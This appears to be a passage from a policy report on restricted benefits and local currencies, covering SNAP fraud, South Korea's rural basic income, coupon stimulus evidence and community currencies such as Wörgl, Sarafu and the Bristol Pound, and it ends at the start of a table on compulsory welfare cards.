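The same 30 cents is the reward for forging a coupon, and criminals did forge and steal gasoline coupons during the war. Filling stations had to turn in customers' coupons to get new supplies, so a station that had sold gasoline without coupons could use forged ones to restock. Forged food stamps mainly cost taxpayers money, whereas forged gasoline coupons leave less fuel for people with genuine ones, who may find the pumps empty.

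If a post-labor government gave people claims on goods in short supply, such as city flats, it would face the wartime problem of black markets. Claims on plentiful goods, such as groceries, would sell at a discount, and most of the harm would fall on the sellers.

### Policing users and shops

The Department of Agriculture concentrates on shops, because only authorised shops can redeem benefits for government money. When officials find that a shop has trafficked benefits, they normally bar it from SNAP permanently, and they can also fine it. The owner can appeal within the department and then in court. Some owners who had trained their staff properly and did not profit themselves may pay a penalty and stay in the program.

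South Korea relies more on the design of the card. When it gave consumption coupons to nearly everyone in summer 2025, some people offered their prepaid cards for sale on second-hand trading apps, and the government threatened to take the money back. Its rural basic income pilot pays by card or mobile phone instead of paper, and officials prefer cards in the resident's name, which are harder to sell. A resident could still ask a member shop to charge the card for a fake purchase and hand back the cash, minus a fee. So counties inspect at least every three months, and they can reclaim money that residents have cashed or sold.

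Checks like these burden people who follow the rules. In the Korean pilot, officials confirm that applicants really live in the county by visiting homes, looking at utility use and asking neighbours. In January 2026 the agriculture ministry had to answer complaints that the checks violated human rights. The checks stop people from claiming money meant for residents of another place, a problem with any payment limited by area.

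In the United States the burden falls heavily on small shops in poor districts. If officials bar a shop by mistake, it loses its SNAP customers until it wins an appeal, and customers without a car may lose the only grocer they can reach. Fortune (2025) reports that Haskins, a critic of the program, wants fewer authorised shops and wants recipients to reapply, even if that makes it harder for eligible people to get benefits.

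American spending on checking shops and reducing trafficking rose by 350% between 2012 and 2023, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. The effect of the extra spending is not yet known because the latest trafficking estimate stops at 2017. State authorities proved $68 million of fraud in the 2023 fiscal year, or 0.06% of benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025). That figure includes people who lied to qualify as well as those who sold benefits, and excludes unproven cases.

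### Theft of benefits

American regulations count both selling and stealing benefits as trafficking. A recipient who sells $100 of benefits for $50 has at least chosen the cash, perhaps to pay an electricity bill, but when a thief empties an account, the recipient loses the month's groceries and gets nothing in return.

Thieves stole $470 million in SNAP benefits from more than 990,000 households in 2025, according to *Scammers Are Stealing Millions From Food Stamp Recipients* (Hager, 2026). That is about $475 per household, more than the average household's monthly benefit. The figures come from Propel, which makes an app for recipients, because the government has stopped tracking these thefts.

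SNAP cards still store their data on a magnetic strip, which criminals copy by attaching skimming devices to card readers in shops. Limiting the cards to groceries does not protect the money, because the thieves buy goods and sell them for cash. In October 2022, four people used 25 copied cards at a San Diego grocery store to buy 3,960 cans of Red Bull and 720 of Monster Energy for $10,747.05.

The microchips in ordinary bank cards would prevent most of this theft. Congress told the Department of Agriculture in late 2022 to write a rule that would make states improve their cards. In January 2026 the department still had not done so, and planned to publish the rule on 30 September, according to Government Executive (2026). In October Hager reported that Congress would not pay for the new cards. Chips would do little to stop trafficking, because a recipient who sells benefits uses a genuine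 card and enters the right code.

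## Payments that must be spent locally or by a deadline

Governments that pay people in local currency, or in coupons that expire, usually want to help shopkeepers. They want recipients to spend the money soon and close to home, and they care much less what people buy. By contrast, American lawmakers limit food stamps to groceries because they want poor families to eat.

Lee Jae-myung made this aim explicit in July 2021, when he was governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, and running for president. In a statement that Koo's *Lee Jae-myung* prints in full, he called basic income in local currency "an economic policy before being a welfare policy". He argued that Korea had plenty of money to invest but its households could not consume enough. If they received money that expired instead of cash, he said, they would spend it at neighbourhood shops. He also warned that jobs would disappear,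 and repeated the warning in Iksan three years later.

The idea of getting people to spend money quickly is much older, and the Austrian town of Wörgl tried it in the 1930s. Lee began his own versions in 2016 as mayor of Seongnam, which paid its 24-year-olds 250,000 won a quarter in local currency. Gyeonggi province did the same from 2019. In 2022 the province began paying 150,000 won a month to people of all ages in Cheongsan, a township near the North Korean border.

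### Spending the money and spending more

A coupon may add nothing to a shop's sales even when people spend it in the right place before the deadline. For example, a woman who spends 400,000 won a month at shops in her county might receive 150,000 won in local currency. She can use it for part of her usual shopping, buy nothing new, and save the cash it replaces, which has no deadline.

Southworth's reasoning about food also applies to local shops. By this reasoning, a place limit changes the spending only of people who would otherwise spend less than their payment in the permitted places, such as a villager who does nearly all his shopping in a larger town. Mental accounting could add to the effect if people think of the local currency as extra money for eating out.

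Researchers measure the effect on shops by the marginal propensity to consume, which here means the share of the payment that becomes new spending. Ordinary cash also raises spending, so the effect of the restriction is only the difference between the shares for restricted payments and for cash.

### The design of South Korea's rural basic income

South Korea's rural basic income is the closest existing program to a universal income paid in restricted money. It started in late February 2026 in ten counties that were losing people. Each resident receives 150,000 won a month (about $112), whatever their age, income or job. Most foreign nationals do not qualify, and newcomers must live in the county for 30 days before they can apply.

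The county loads the money onto a bank card or a phone. Residents can spend it at shops that have registered to accept local currency, but generally not at those with annual sales above 3 billion won, about $2.2 million. The rule keeps out large supermarkets, though some cooperatives and local food stores are exempt. In principle, people must spend the money in their own part of the county. A Korean county consists of towns, where most of the shops are, and rural townships, which may have hardly any. Where shops are scarce, officials can join several townships into one spending area.

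Town residents have three months to spend each payment and township residents have six. Unspent money goes back to the government. The state pays 40% of the cost, and the province and the county pay 30% each. Some counties add their own money, including Gurye, where residents get 200,000 won.

A payment of 150,000 won a month is still a small income. In 2021 Lee Jae-myung set a final target of 500,000 won a month, the amount the poorest households received for living expenses. Paying even 150,000 won a month to all of South Korea's roughly 51 million people would cost about 92 trillion won a year.

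The agriculture ministry chose seven more counties for the scheme in June 2026, and they began paying in August. Another 19 will join in January 2027, according to a report in a Busan newspaper (김, 2026, *농어촌 기본소득 19개군 새로 참여…경남은 산청 1곳 선정*). The scheme will then cover 36 of the 69 counties that the government classes as losing population.

### Use, shops and sales

The ministry publishes favourable figures, and 파이낸셜뉴스's *17개 군에 월 15만원 풀었더니…인구·가맹점 늘고 창업도 활기* (2026) gives those for the end of October.

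| | First ten counties | Seven counties added in June |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Eligible residents | 325,000 | 185,000 |
| Residents who applied | 314,000 | 178,000 |
| Total paid | 428.8 billion won | 88.0 billion won |
| Share already used | 94.4% | 87.1% |

About 96% of eligible people in both groups applied, a very high rate for a public benefit. One reason is that nobody has to prove they are poor.

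The share of the money used is much less informative. Anyone who leaves a balance past the deadline loses it, so nearly everyone will use nearly all of it, including the woman who saved her own cash instead. The share spent locally also means little, because residents could not have spent the money anywhere else.

The number of registered shops rose by 3,727 in the 17 counties, and people opened 1,148 new businesses, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *장터가 찾아오고 마을엔 약국·미용실도…월 15만원이 바꾼 농촌의 일상* (2026). Most of the increase in registered shops may not be growth, because existing shops have to register before they can accept the money. By the end of June, four counties in the south-western province of North Jeolla had 469 more registered shops than before, but only 67 of those had newly opened, as 김 (2026) reports in *전북 농어촌기본소득, '인구·상권·선순환' 세마리 토끼 잡다*. New businesses are a better sign of growth, and in the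 first ten counties, 46% of them opened in townships, where shops had been closing for years.

Card sales are a similarly weak measure. The ministry says that they grew faster in the pilot counties than in other shrinking areas. But in Okcheon, one of the first ten counties, township shops that used to deal in cash have installed card terminals, according to *옥천군 농어촌 기본소득 1년…인구 늘고 마을 활력* (소, 2026). Recorded card sales rise when customers switch from cash to card, even if the shops sell no more than before.

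Okcheon also offers the most striking sales figure, an 81% rise at nine restaurants between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. 소 (2026), in *"기본소득 통했나?"…옥천군 음식점 매출 평균 81% 늘어*, quotes the county's basic income official as saying that nine restaurants are too few to generalise from. The comparison also seems to count only local-currency payments, from all sources, including farmers' allowances and money that residents loaded themselves. A regular customer who switched from paying by bank card to paying with her basic income would therefore appear as new sales.

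This kind of switching, or something like it, appears to be large in Okcheon. The county had paid out 78.8 billion won of basic income by early December, in eleven payments, but the total local currency circulating there in the first eleven months rose by only 59.5 billion won on the year before. Even if one or two payments fell outside those months, residents must have used less local currency of other kinds, partly because a national coupon scheme had inflated the 2025 figure. Residents may also have stopped loading their own money once the county was giving them some.

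The strongest evidence that shops benefit is a survey of 1,283 residents and shopkeepers in the four North Jeolla counties, in which 60% of shops said they had new customers. Basic income made up 36% of what customers paid. The share was 41% in townships and 20% in towns, which fits the theory, since the place limit constrains villagers who used to shop in town. Residents spent the largest shares of the money on eating out (24%), groceries (14%) and fuel (9%).

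Shopkeepers in the older Gyeonggi scheme described the same dependence to Lee when he visited Cheongsan as president. Asia Economy's *President Lee Visits Basic Income Pilot Area* quotes the owner of a fried chicken shop who had been about to close, and a mill owner who took about 80% of his sales in local currency. The county head counted 109 more businesses, mostly restaurants. A business that takes most of its money from one public scheme would be in trouble if the scheme ended.

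The local-spending rule also applies only to the first purchase. The chicken shop exchanges the local currency for ordinary won, which it may send to a supplier in another province. In the North Jeolla survey, 51% of shops said they bought their materials locally, up seven percentage points in a quarter. Officials are trying to keep more of the money local after the first purchase. In Gurye, bakeries sell bread made from wheat grown and milled locally, so part of what a resident pays for a loaf goes to local farmers and a local mill.

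### People who moved in

The government advertises population growth more than any other result. The pilot areas gained 4.5% in a year, and the number of young people rose by nearly 8%, according to 이데일리's *월 15만원의 기적…인구감소 지역에 돈 풀자 청년 8% 늘었다* (2026). By contrast, the 69 shrinking counties had lost 11.2% of their people over the previous ten years.

The payment almost certainly caused much of the population growth, because people moved as soon as they heard the news. The ministry added Boeun county to the scheme on 11 June, with payments due to start in August. By 30 July, before anyone had been paid, 1,079 people had registered there as newcomers and 269 had left, as 소 (2026) reports in *농어촌 기본소득 통했다…보은군 전입인구 1000명 돌파*. After births and deaths, the county's population had grown by 2.5% in seven weeks.

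It is much less clear that rural Korea as a whole gained. By the end of October, 7,363 people had moved into the four North Jeolla counties, but 2,994 of them (41%) came from elsewhere in the same province (김 2026, *고창·임실군, 내년부터 군민 1인당 15만원 기본소득 받는다*). Some of these people may have left other shrinking counties. The net gain was only 2,666, because people continued to leave and die. A registered address also doesn't mean that someone has settled for good, since a student, for example, can register at her grandparents' house for as long as the payments last.

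Such moves also distort the ministry's comparison with counties outside the pilot. Suppose two counties have 30,000 people each, and 300 move from the one that does not pay to the one that does. The first shrinks by 1% and the second grows by 1%, so the comparison shows a gap of two percentage points in population growth, although their combined population has not changed.

The counties that joined were not typical either. In November 2026, 34 of the 52 eligible counties applied for the next round, according to 이데일리's *‘월 15만원’ 농어촌 기본소득에 34개군 신청…19일 잠정 발표 예정* (2026). A panel of experts chose among them, partly for their plans to involve residents and keep the scheme going. Counties with energetic officials and good plans might have done better than their neighbours even without the scheme. In South Gyeongsang, all nine counties not yet taking part wanted to join, but the province put forward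 only one because paying its share for all nine would have cost more than 190 billion won a year.

Comparing these counties with others can at best show the combined effect of the payment and the restriction, because no county pays the same 150,000 won in cash. Cash would also have drawn newcomers, perhaps more of them, since they could have saved it or spent it online. Some of it would have been spent at the chicken shop.

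The pilot runs to the end of 2027, but the government is not waiting for the results. By June, Lee was already speaking of making the scheme permanent (최, 2026, *화천·보은·진안·무주·구례·보성·청송 살면 月15만원 받는다*). According to an analysis in *농촌 기본소득 1.2조 확대에 재정부담 우려* (김, 2026), a large expansion before the evaluation ends would weaken the test. From January, only 33 shrinking counties will be left for comparison, and they will be the ones that did not apply, could not pay or were not chosen by the panel.

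### Too few shops, and officials at the door

The limit on where the money can be spent is hardest on people in townships with few shops, whom it should help most. A township may have one small store and no pharmacy, and residents of such places told the ministry that they had too few places to spend the money. The only sizeable sellers are often petrol stations, convenience stores and the farm cooperatives' supermarkets. Residents may spend only a limited amount at them, 50,000 won a month in the general rules. Without this cap, a few large sellers would take most of the money. In Boeun, people complained about a similar monthly cap of 60,000 won, and the county promised to ask the ministry for a change.

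The ministry has loosened the rules twice. In March it let residents pay at local emergency hospitals with sales above the 3 billion won ceiling. In September it raised the number of business types where people can spend the money freely from five to seven, and it let villagers pay for taxis based in town. *Monthly basic income of 200,000 won circulates within community in Gurye experiment* (Kim, 2026) reports that the new rules let some counties choose two more types of business, such as laundries, to exempt from the cap. Each exception makes the payment slightly more like cash and slightly reduces the amount that goes to the village shops the rules protect.

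Another answer is to bring shops to the people. Okcheon runs a mobile market that visits remote villages, and elsewhere pharmacies and gyms have opened where there were none. Township stores that used to stock only basic goods now sell fruit, vegetables and meat. Residents' cooperatives do much of this work. At a meeting in November the ministry looked for ways to turn the extra spending into local jobs and services. *Rural basic income linked to local jobs, services* (Kim, 2026) reports that care and everyday services are in short supply in the countryside because the population is ageing and shrinking. In *Can monthly vouchers revive South Korea's shrinking rural communities?* (CNA, 2026), officials said that reversing decades of decline would take much more than cash incentives.

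Residents also face home visits and questions to their neighbours, which led to human rights complaints in January. A recipient must generally spend at least three days a week in the county. Local committees decide doubtful cases, such as a student who studies in another city, a worker who comes home at weekends, or a patient in a distant hospital. Officials can check a newcomer for up to 90 days before paying, but they then pay the arrears. People can report neighbours they suspect of cheating.

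A cash payment to the same counties would also need these checks, but a payment to everyone in the country would not, even in a currency that could be spent only near home.

### How much new spending coupons have produced

Other governments have handed out one-time coupons during recessions, and researchers have estimated how much the coupons added to spending. These estimates are better than anything yet available for the Korean counties.

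In 1999 Japan gave about 31 million people, mainly families with children under 15, coupons worth 20,000 yen each. People had to spend them within six months in the municipality that issued them. *Did Japan's Shopping Coupon Program Increase Spending?* (Hsieh, Shimizutani and Hori, 2010) compared families that qualified with families that did not. Spending on goods such as clothes rose by 10% to 20% of the coupons' value, or 2,000 to 4,000 yen per person, and the study found no increase in spending on food or services. A government survey of recipients had put the new spending at about a third of the coupons' value.

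In January 2009 Taiwan gave every citizen vouchers worth NT$3,600, then a little over $100, which expired at the end of September. People could use them all over the island, so the main restriction was the deadline. Kan, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Understanding Consumption Behavior*, surveyed recipients and estimated that about a quarter of the value became new spending.

South Korea's emergency payment of 2020 gave a family of four a million won, which they had to spend by the end of August, mostly at smaller shops in their home region. The Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, estimated from card sales that 26% to 36% of the money became new sales. Furniture and clothes shops gained the most. Restaurants, which the pandemic had hurt badly, gained little.

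| Scheme | Deadline | New spending per 100 of public money |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1999 | Six months | 10 to 20 |
| Taiwan, 2009 | About eight months | About 25 |
| South Korea, 2020 | Three and a half months | 26 to 36 |
| Chinese digital coupons, 2020 | Often a matter of days | 340 to 580 |

During the pandemic, local governments in China issued coupons through phone payment apps, each giving a discount on a purchase above a minimum. *"Quick Response" Economic Stimulus* (Xing, Zou and colleagues, 2023) estimated that each yuan of public money raised spending by 3.4 to 5.8 yuan. The effect can be this large because the customer pays most of the bill. For example, a coupon might take 10 yuan off a restaurant bill of at least 40. If it brings in a customer who would have stayed at home, and she spends 40 yuan, the restaurant earns 40 and the government pays only 10. If she would have come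 anyway, the coupon adds nothing, so a great many coupons must have changed what people did.

Most of that money came from the customers themselves. Such a coupon is a good way to fill restaurants in a slump but a poor form of income, because a person must spend 30 yuan of her own to use the 10.

The other three schemes gave people spending power outright, and their results are no better than those of plain cash. Johnson, Parker and Souleles (2006), in *Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001*, estimated that American families spent 20% to 40% of a tax rebate on everyday goods and services within about three months. The countries, years and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results give no sign that a deadline several months away raises spending much.

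A short deadline may be different. *Five Facts about MPCs* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which Boehm, Fize and Jaravel gave French households prepaid cards worth 300 euros in 2022. Households with an ordinary card raised their total spending by 23% of its value within a month. The figure was 61% when the card expired after three weeks, and 35% when the unspent balance lost 10% a week. All of these households could have used the card for their usual shopping and saved their own money, but many of those with the deadline evidently did not. This is hard to explain if people treat money as fungible, and it is the best evidence that an expiry date can work as Lee says. But the trial measured only the first month after a single gift, and people would probably have made some of the extra purchases later anyway. If a payment came every month for years, they might have few purchases left to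 bring forward.

South Korea repeated the experiment on a larger scale in the summer of 2025, soon after Lee became president. His government gave nearly everyone at least 150,000 won in consumption coupons, with more for poor people and those in shrinking areas, and then another 100,000 won to about 90% of the population. People could spend the coupons only in their home area, at shops below the same 3 billion won ceiling, and the coupons expired on 30 November. Because almost everyone received the first round within weeks, there was almost no comparison group for measuring its effect. If the coupons raised spending at the same rate as the 2020 payment, about 13 trillion won in coupons produced between 3.4 and 4.7 trillion won of new spending.

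### One town's gain and its neighbour's loss

All these estimates concern total spending. A local currency also moves spending from one place to another. In September 2020, Song Kyung-ho and Lee Hwan-woong of the Korea Institute of Public Finance, a state research body, argued that most of the benefit came from this shift.

An example with two neighbouring towns illustrates Song and Lee's argument. Shops in each town take 10 billion won a month. When the first town issues a local currency, its residents move 1 billion won of spending from the second town's shops to their own, so the first town's shops take 11 billion and the second's take 9 billion. The second town then issues its own currency and wins the business back. Each town's shops take 10 billion again, but both towns now pay for cards, staff and the discounts that persuade people to use local currency. Song and Lee estimate that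 this waste came to about 226 billion won in 2020. Using business records from 2010 to 2018, they found that local currencies helped supermarkets and food shops but had no clear effect on total local sales or jobs.

Lee Jae-myung, then governor of Gyeonggi, reacted furiously and demanded an investigation of the institute. The province's own research institute replied more usefully that most Korean local currencies were tiny until 2019, so records that end in 2018 are weak evidence about the large schemes that followed. That is a fair objection to the statistics, but it does not answer the argument about the two towns, which would hold just as well with better data.

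The argument is weaker against the rural pilot than against the discount schemes of 2020. The national government pays part of the cost, so some of the money is new to the county. And if a villager in Muju buys his groceries there instead of in a city, a shrinking county gains at the expense of a place that isn't shrinking, which the government would count as success. But the objection applies in full when the gain comes from a neighboring county that is also shrinking. It also applies to the 60% of the cost that provinces and counties bear, because they may have to cut other services to pay it. None of the figures for shops and sales include the local loss from those cuts.

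### Maricá's oil money

Maricá, a Brazilian coastal city near Rio de Janeiro, has paid a basic income in its own currency for years. The city receives large royalties from offshore oil. In 2013 it launched the mumbuca, which is worth one real and works only in Maricá, by card or phone. A community bank runs the system, and shops can exchange their mumbucas for reais.

At the end of 2019 Maricá began paying 130 mumbucas a month each to about 42,000 people, and it raised this to 300 during the pandemic. It later extended the payment to some 90,000 people, nearly half of its population. Recipients must have lived in the city for three years and have a household income of no more than three times the minimum wage. The income limit makes the scheme less universal than the Korean one. The residence rule is a simpler way than home visits to prevent people from moving in for the money and collecting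 it soon afterwards.

Maricá shares out wealth that a few oil platforms produce and very few of its residents earn, much as the proposals for AI would share the income of machines. It can afford to be generous because it has an unusual windfall and fewer people than a single district of Rio. Its place limit also raises a problem that the Korean county schemes have not yet faced. Maricá imports most of what it consumes, so it must keep finding reais for the shops that cash in their mumbucas, and the currency is only as secure as the oil royalties behind it.

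## Community currencies

A group of users or a charity can also issue a community currency, which its members accept from one another alongside national money. Shops in Maricá and the Korean counties can exchange local currency for ordinary money because oil royalties or taxes cover the cost. A community group rarely has that kind of income, so its currency is worth only what other members will sell for it.

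### What backs the tokens

*Complementary Currencies for Humanitarian Aid* (Ussher, Ebert et al., 2021) divides community currencies into convertible currencies and mutual credit. The issuer of a convertible currency keeps national money in reserve and pays it out when members return their tokens. BerkShares, a local currency in Massachusetts, work this way. A shopper pays a bank $95 for 100 BerkShares, and a shop that cashes them in gets $95. The shop therefore bears the 5% discount unless it spends the notes with another member.

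Mutual credit needs no reserve. Members start with a balance of zero, which falls when they buy and rises when they sell. Suppose a baker buys vegetables from a farmer for 30 tokens. Her balance falls to −30 and his rises to 30. He spends his tokens at a hairdresser's, and the hairdresser spends them on the baker's bread. All three are back at zero, and they have traded goods and services worth 90 tokens without any national money.

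If the hairdresser doesn't want bread, the baker stays in debt. If the baker then leaves the group, the hairdresser has 30 tokens that nobody has to honour. Shops that buy their stock from outside the group have a similar problem, because wholesalers want national money and the shops' tokens pile up. Letting shops convert their tokens into national money solves this, but Ussher and colleagues point out that tokens stop circulating once shops cash them in, and somebody has to pay for the reserve that backs them.

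A person with nothing to sell gains little from either convertible tokens or mutual credit. She needs national money to buy the tokens, and under mutual credit she can only get a loan she cannot repay.

### Gesell and the Wörgl notes

In 1890, Silvio Gesell, a German businessman living in Argentina, proposed money that would lose value over time. He thought people hoarded money in bad times because it keeps its value while goods rot or rust. Under his proposal, holders would regularly have to buy a stamp to keep each note valid. The American economist Irving Fisher later promoted this kind of money as "stamp scrip" and recounts Gesell's proposal in *Stamp Scrip* (1933).

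The Austrian town of Wörgl began issuing its own notes on 31 July 1932 and used them to pay workers on public projects. Whoever held a note at the end of the month had to buy a stamp worth 1% of its face value, so keeping a 10-schilling note for a year cost 1.20 schillings. People could avoid the charge by spending the note or paying local taxes with it.

According to the usual accounts, Wörgl printed about 32,000 schillings in notes, but only a little over 5,000 were in circulation on average. That was little more than one schilling for each of the town's roughly 4,000 inhabitants. Yet Mises Daily, published by an American free-market institute, describes a boom in public works that raised employment and business throughout the town. Citéco's *The Wörgl Experiment in Tyrol, Austria* reports that other Austrian towns planned to copy the scheme.

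The Austrian central bank objected before the first notes appeared and stopped the experiment on 1 September 1933. An administrative court banned the currency at the end of that year.

The notes probably helped Wörgl, but whether the monthly charge helped is much less clear. Hiring unemployed people for public works creates jobs whatever money the town pays them in. The charge was also small, at 1% a month, and even the French prepaid card that lost 10% a week raised spending only somewhat more than an ordinary card did.

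Wörgl's fame also helped fund the experiment, because collectors bought notes that the town never had to redeem. CoinsWeekly's *The Year of the Freigeld in Wörgl* reports that collectors had taken a third of the notes by late summer 1933. A hundred towns copying Wörgl could not all have raised money this way. The scheme lasted 13 months, too short a time to tell whether people would have kept accepting the notes after the slump.

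### Argentina's barter clubs

In Argentina, millions of people used community currencies during an economic collapse. The first barter club opened in 1995 with 30 members, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002). The organisers called members "prosumers" because each was supposed to produce as well as consume. People brought food, clothes or services to a market and paid each other in printed credits.

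Argentina went into recession in 1998, and by 2002 its economy had shrunk by a quarter. Estimates of how many people used the country's barter clubs at their peak range from about 2.5 million to 5 million, out of a population of some 37 million. In *Large-scale currency circuits as anti-crisis mechanism*, Gómez calls the clubs the largest system of their kind in the world and credits them with greatly increasing what thousands of poor households could consume.

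The clubs then shrank as fast as they had grown. Valente blames inflation, speculation, shortages and counterfeit credits. Issuing too many credits raises prices. Suppose 100 members hold 50 credits each, and the goods at their market sell for 5,000 credits in all. If 50 newcomers then receive 50 credits each but bring nothing to sell, people have 7,500 credits to spend on the same goods. Prices rise by half, and the older members' credits lose a third of their value. Forged credits raise prices in the same way, but nobody knows how many were printed or how much of the inflation they caused. Once credits bought less, members with food to sell had a good reason to keep it or sell it for pesos.

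*Considering monetary federalism from the Argentinian trueque (1995-2002)* (Saiag, 2013) describes the national network of the 1990s as a federation in which different groups issued credits in a common unit. From 2000, two large networks issued their credits centrally instead. A central issuer that printed too much could push up prices in every club that used its notes. *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* (Gómez, 2012) compares four ways of governing the networks and finds that some survived the fall much better than others.

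In 2002 Argentina also began paying unemployed heads of household 150 pesos a month in cash. Families who received the money had less need of credits, so the decline may have been partly due to this better alternative and not only to the clubs' mistakes.

### Who trades with whom in Sarafu

The most detailed records come from Kenya, where the charity Grassroots Economics has run community currencies in poor districts since 2010. One of these, Bangla-Pesa, gave 200 tokens, worth about $2, to each of 100 to 200 small businesses in a Mombasa slum. The tokens expired after a year unless members had them stamped, and each member could renew only 200, so a shop that had collected 500 would lose 300. The most popular shops limited how many tokens they accepted.

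In January 2020 the charity merged its currencies into Sarafu, a token that people send by mobile phone and treat as worth one Kenyan shilling, or about one US cent. The Red Cross promoted it during the pandemic. According to *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021* (Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick, 2022), the number of registered accounts rose from 8,354 to about 55,000 in 17 months. Ussher and colleagues counted far fewer active users, with about 2,000 a month at the end of 2019, 10,000 in mid-2020 and 2,000 again by July 2021. Ruddick, who founded Grassroots Economics, co-wrote both studies.

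*Circulation of a digital community currency* (Mattsson, Criscione and Takes, 2023) traced 293.7 million Sarafu, about $2.9 million, as it moved between some 40,000 accounts. Software identified groups of accounts that mostly paid each other. Five groups contained 99.7% of the money, and four of them each matched a single area. These groups contained smaller ones, some of them probably single villages. The average user was in a smaller group with about 2,000 others, two-thirds of whom did a different kind of work.

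Tokens also tended to return to the same people. If a vegetable seller pays a driver, who buys from a shop, whose owner buys vegetables, the tokens have gone round a loop of three. Loops of two or three people were far more common than if people had traded at random. The accounts at the centre often belonged to *chamas*, local savings groups many of whose members are women.

The tokens stayed local, as the charity intended, but they may not have caused the trade, because neighbours also buy from each other in shillings. The records give each seller's occupation but not what people bought.

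Many Sarafu users did not take a full part. *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (2026) leaves out accounts that only paid or only received, along with payments of less than one Sarafu. The remaining 24,000 or so accounts handled nearly all the money. The other 16,000 or so seem never to have both earned and spent tokens in any meaningful way, and many of their holders had probably spent their free starting tokens and left.

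Shops accumulated the tokens that these people spent. At the end of March 2020, a quarter of members had more than 400 Sarafu, and a few had over 25,000, or about $250. Some of them could not find enough local suppliers who would take tokens.

The free tokens also provided very little income. New accounts received 400 Sarafu (about $4) at first, and later 50 plus a bonus for confirming their details. Grassroots Economics created 36.3 million Sarafu in 17 months, including balances carried over from the older currencies, or about 660 ($6.60) per account. People who wanted to spend more than that had to sell something.

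### Turning Sarafu into shillings

*Holding Periods* (2022) describes Sarafu as almost completely closed off from the national currency. The main exception was for the savings groups. Until mid-2020, a group that traded enough could sell donors up to half of its tokens each month for shillings, with a limit of 30,000 Sarafu ($300). Donors bought about 6.2 million Sarafu ($62,000) in 270 transactions. Later the charity let the groups buy food with Sarafu and paid the shops in shillings. By the end of 2020 it was giving the groups shillings or farm supplies directly.

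In *Gaming the System*, Kiaka, Oloko and colleagues found that users had learned to turn Sarafu into this donor money. Some of the recorded trade may therefore have been an effort to qualify for cash. The charity also rewarded active accounts with extra tokens, and Ussher and colleagues warn that users may have made some payments only to appear active.

From February 2021, Grassroots Economics charged 2% a month on balances, twice the rate in Wörgl. About the same number of active users made about three times as many payments in July 2021 as at the end of 2019, but the rewards may have caused much of that rise.

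*Community Currencies as Crisis Response* (Mqamelo, 2021) reports a randomised trial from late 2020 in which some users received extra tokens worth $30 in three weekly payments. Their monthly income rose by $23.17, their spending by $16.30 and their balances by $93.51. Sarafu was a nearly closed system, so a balance could grow by more than the gift only if other users paid in tokens or the charity issued more. At least some of the recipients' gain probably came from other users' balances. The trial measured the effect of extra tokens, so it gives little evidence on whether people would have done better with $30 in shillings.

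Since 2023 savings groups have issued their own vouchers, which people can redeem for the group's goods and services. *Affordances of digital and blockchain-based community currencies* (Evite, 2026) is based on two months in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, spent mainly with two groups. Evite lived in housing the charity provided. Members take turns working on each other's farms and use the vouchers to record who owes work to whom. Of 74 groups, 72 had done this at least once. Someone with no goods or cash can take part by working, but someone too ill or old to work builds up a debt. Groups can suspend members who repeatedly fail to do their share.

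### The Bristol Pound

The Bristol Pound had much stronger backing than Sarafu. It ran in the English city of Bristol from 2012 to 2021, as paper notes and electronic money. Businesses could exchange each one for a pound sterling, and the organisers kept the money behind the paper notes in a separate trust account. Residents could also pay their council tax in it. Petz and Finch (2025) explain in *The Rise and Fall of the Bristol Pound* why this was not enough. Finch managed the scheme in its last years, and the two write frankly about its failures.

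At its peak the scheme had about 1,300 individual members in a city of some 470,000 people, and only about a tenth of them, around 130 people, paid with it in a typical month. In a 2014 survey of 204 members, 82% were graduates. Members had to put in their own sterling first, and supporting independent shops often meant paying more or travelling further. Finch told The Bristol Cable that the organisers had made it "kind of exclusive" by what they asked of people.

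About 630 businesses opened electronic Bristol Pound accounts, mostly hoping for new customers. They reported that few came, and that some existing customers switched to paying in the currency. The shops had to train staff and keep more complicated accounts, and few found local suppliers they wanted to pay in Bristol Pounds. As shops left, members had fewer places to spend the currency and used it less, which drove out more shops. The currency also seemed slow compared with contactless payment by phone.

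The organisation received over £1.2 million in grants over eight years, about £150,000 a year, though funders gave much of it for side projects. Finch calculated that the scheme would have needed to be 50 to 100 times bigger to pay for itself. By autumn 2019 the organisers had decided to end it. Electronic payments stopped in August 2020, and the last notes expired in September 2021.

Petz and Finch think that paying benefits in Bristol Pounds was probably the only way to reach a much wider group. They contrast Bristol with Barcelona, where some poor residents received certain benefits in a local currency called the REC. Doing the same in Bristol would have given poor people money they did not have to earn or buy first. But it would also have removed a useful test of the currency, because members could stop using it when it became inconvenient, and many did. Households paid in Bristol Pounds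 would have had to keep using them even as shops left the scheme.

### Paying a regular income in tokens

A one-off gift of tokens is fairly easy to issue, but a monthly income is much harder, because each payment adds to the tokens that shops already hold. Suppose a charity pays every resident *b* tokens a month and charges a fraction *d* of all balances each month, as Gesell proposed. The number of tokens stops growing when the charge removes as many as the charity adds, which happens when the average balance is

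*b* / *d*

With a monthly payment of 100 tokens and Sarafu's monthly charge of 2%, the average balance would climb towards 5,000 tokens, or 50 months of income. With Wörgl's 1% charge, it would climb towards 10,000. Shops would probably refuse the tokens long before then, or raise their prices as sellers did in Argentina. Keeping the average balance at two months' income would require a charge of 50% a month, and hardly anyone would want to be paid in the tokens at that rate.

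The issuer therefore needs another way to take tokens back. It can sell goods for them, accept them as taxes, or buy them with national money. Grassroots Economics relied on donors, who bought back only a small part of what people traded. A government can collect taxes, so it can run a local currency too large for a charity to run. But unless it collects a large share of the tokens in taxes, it needs almost as much national money as it would to pay people in cash.

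## Compulsory welfare cards and what their users report

Governments in Australia and Germany have moved benefits once paid as ordinary money onto restricted cards, usually without asking the recipients. Members of the Bristol Pound, by contrast, could go back to sterling whenever they liked. Households in the food aid trials received something extra, whereas card recipients got the same sum with less freedom to spend it.

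| Scheme | Who had to take part | Share of benefits locked | What the locked money could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income management, Northern Territory, from 2007 | At first, Aboriginal people on benefits in chosen communities | At least half | Buy alcohol, tobacco, pornography or gambling, become cash, or work outside approved shops |
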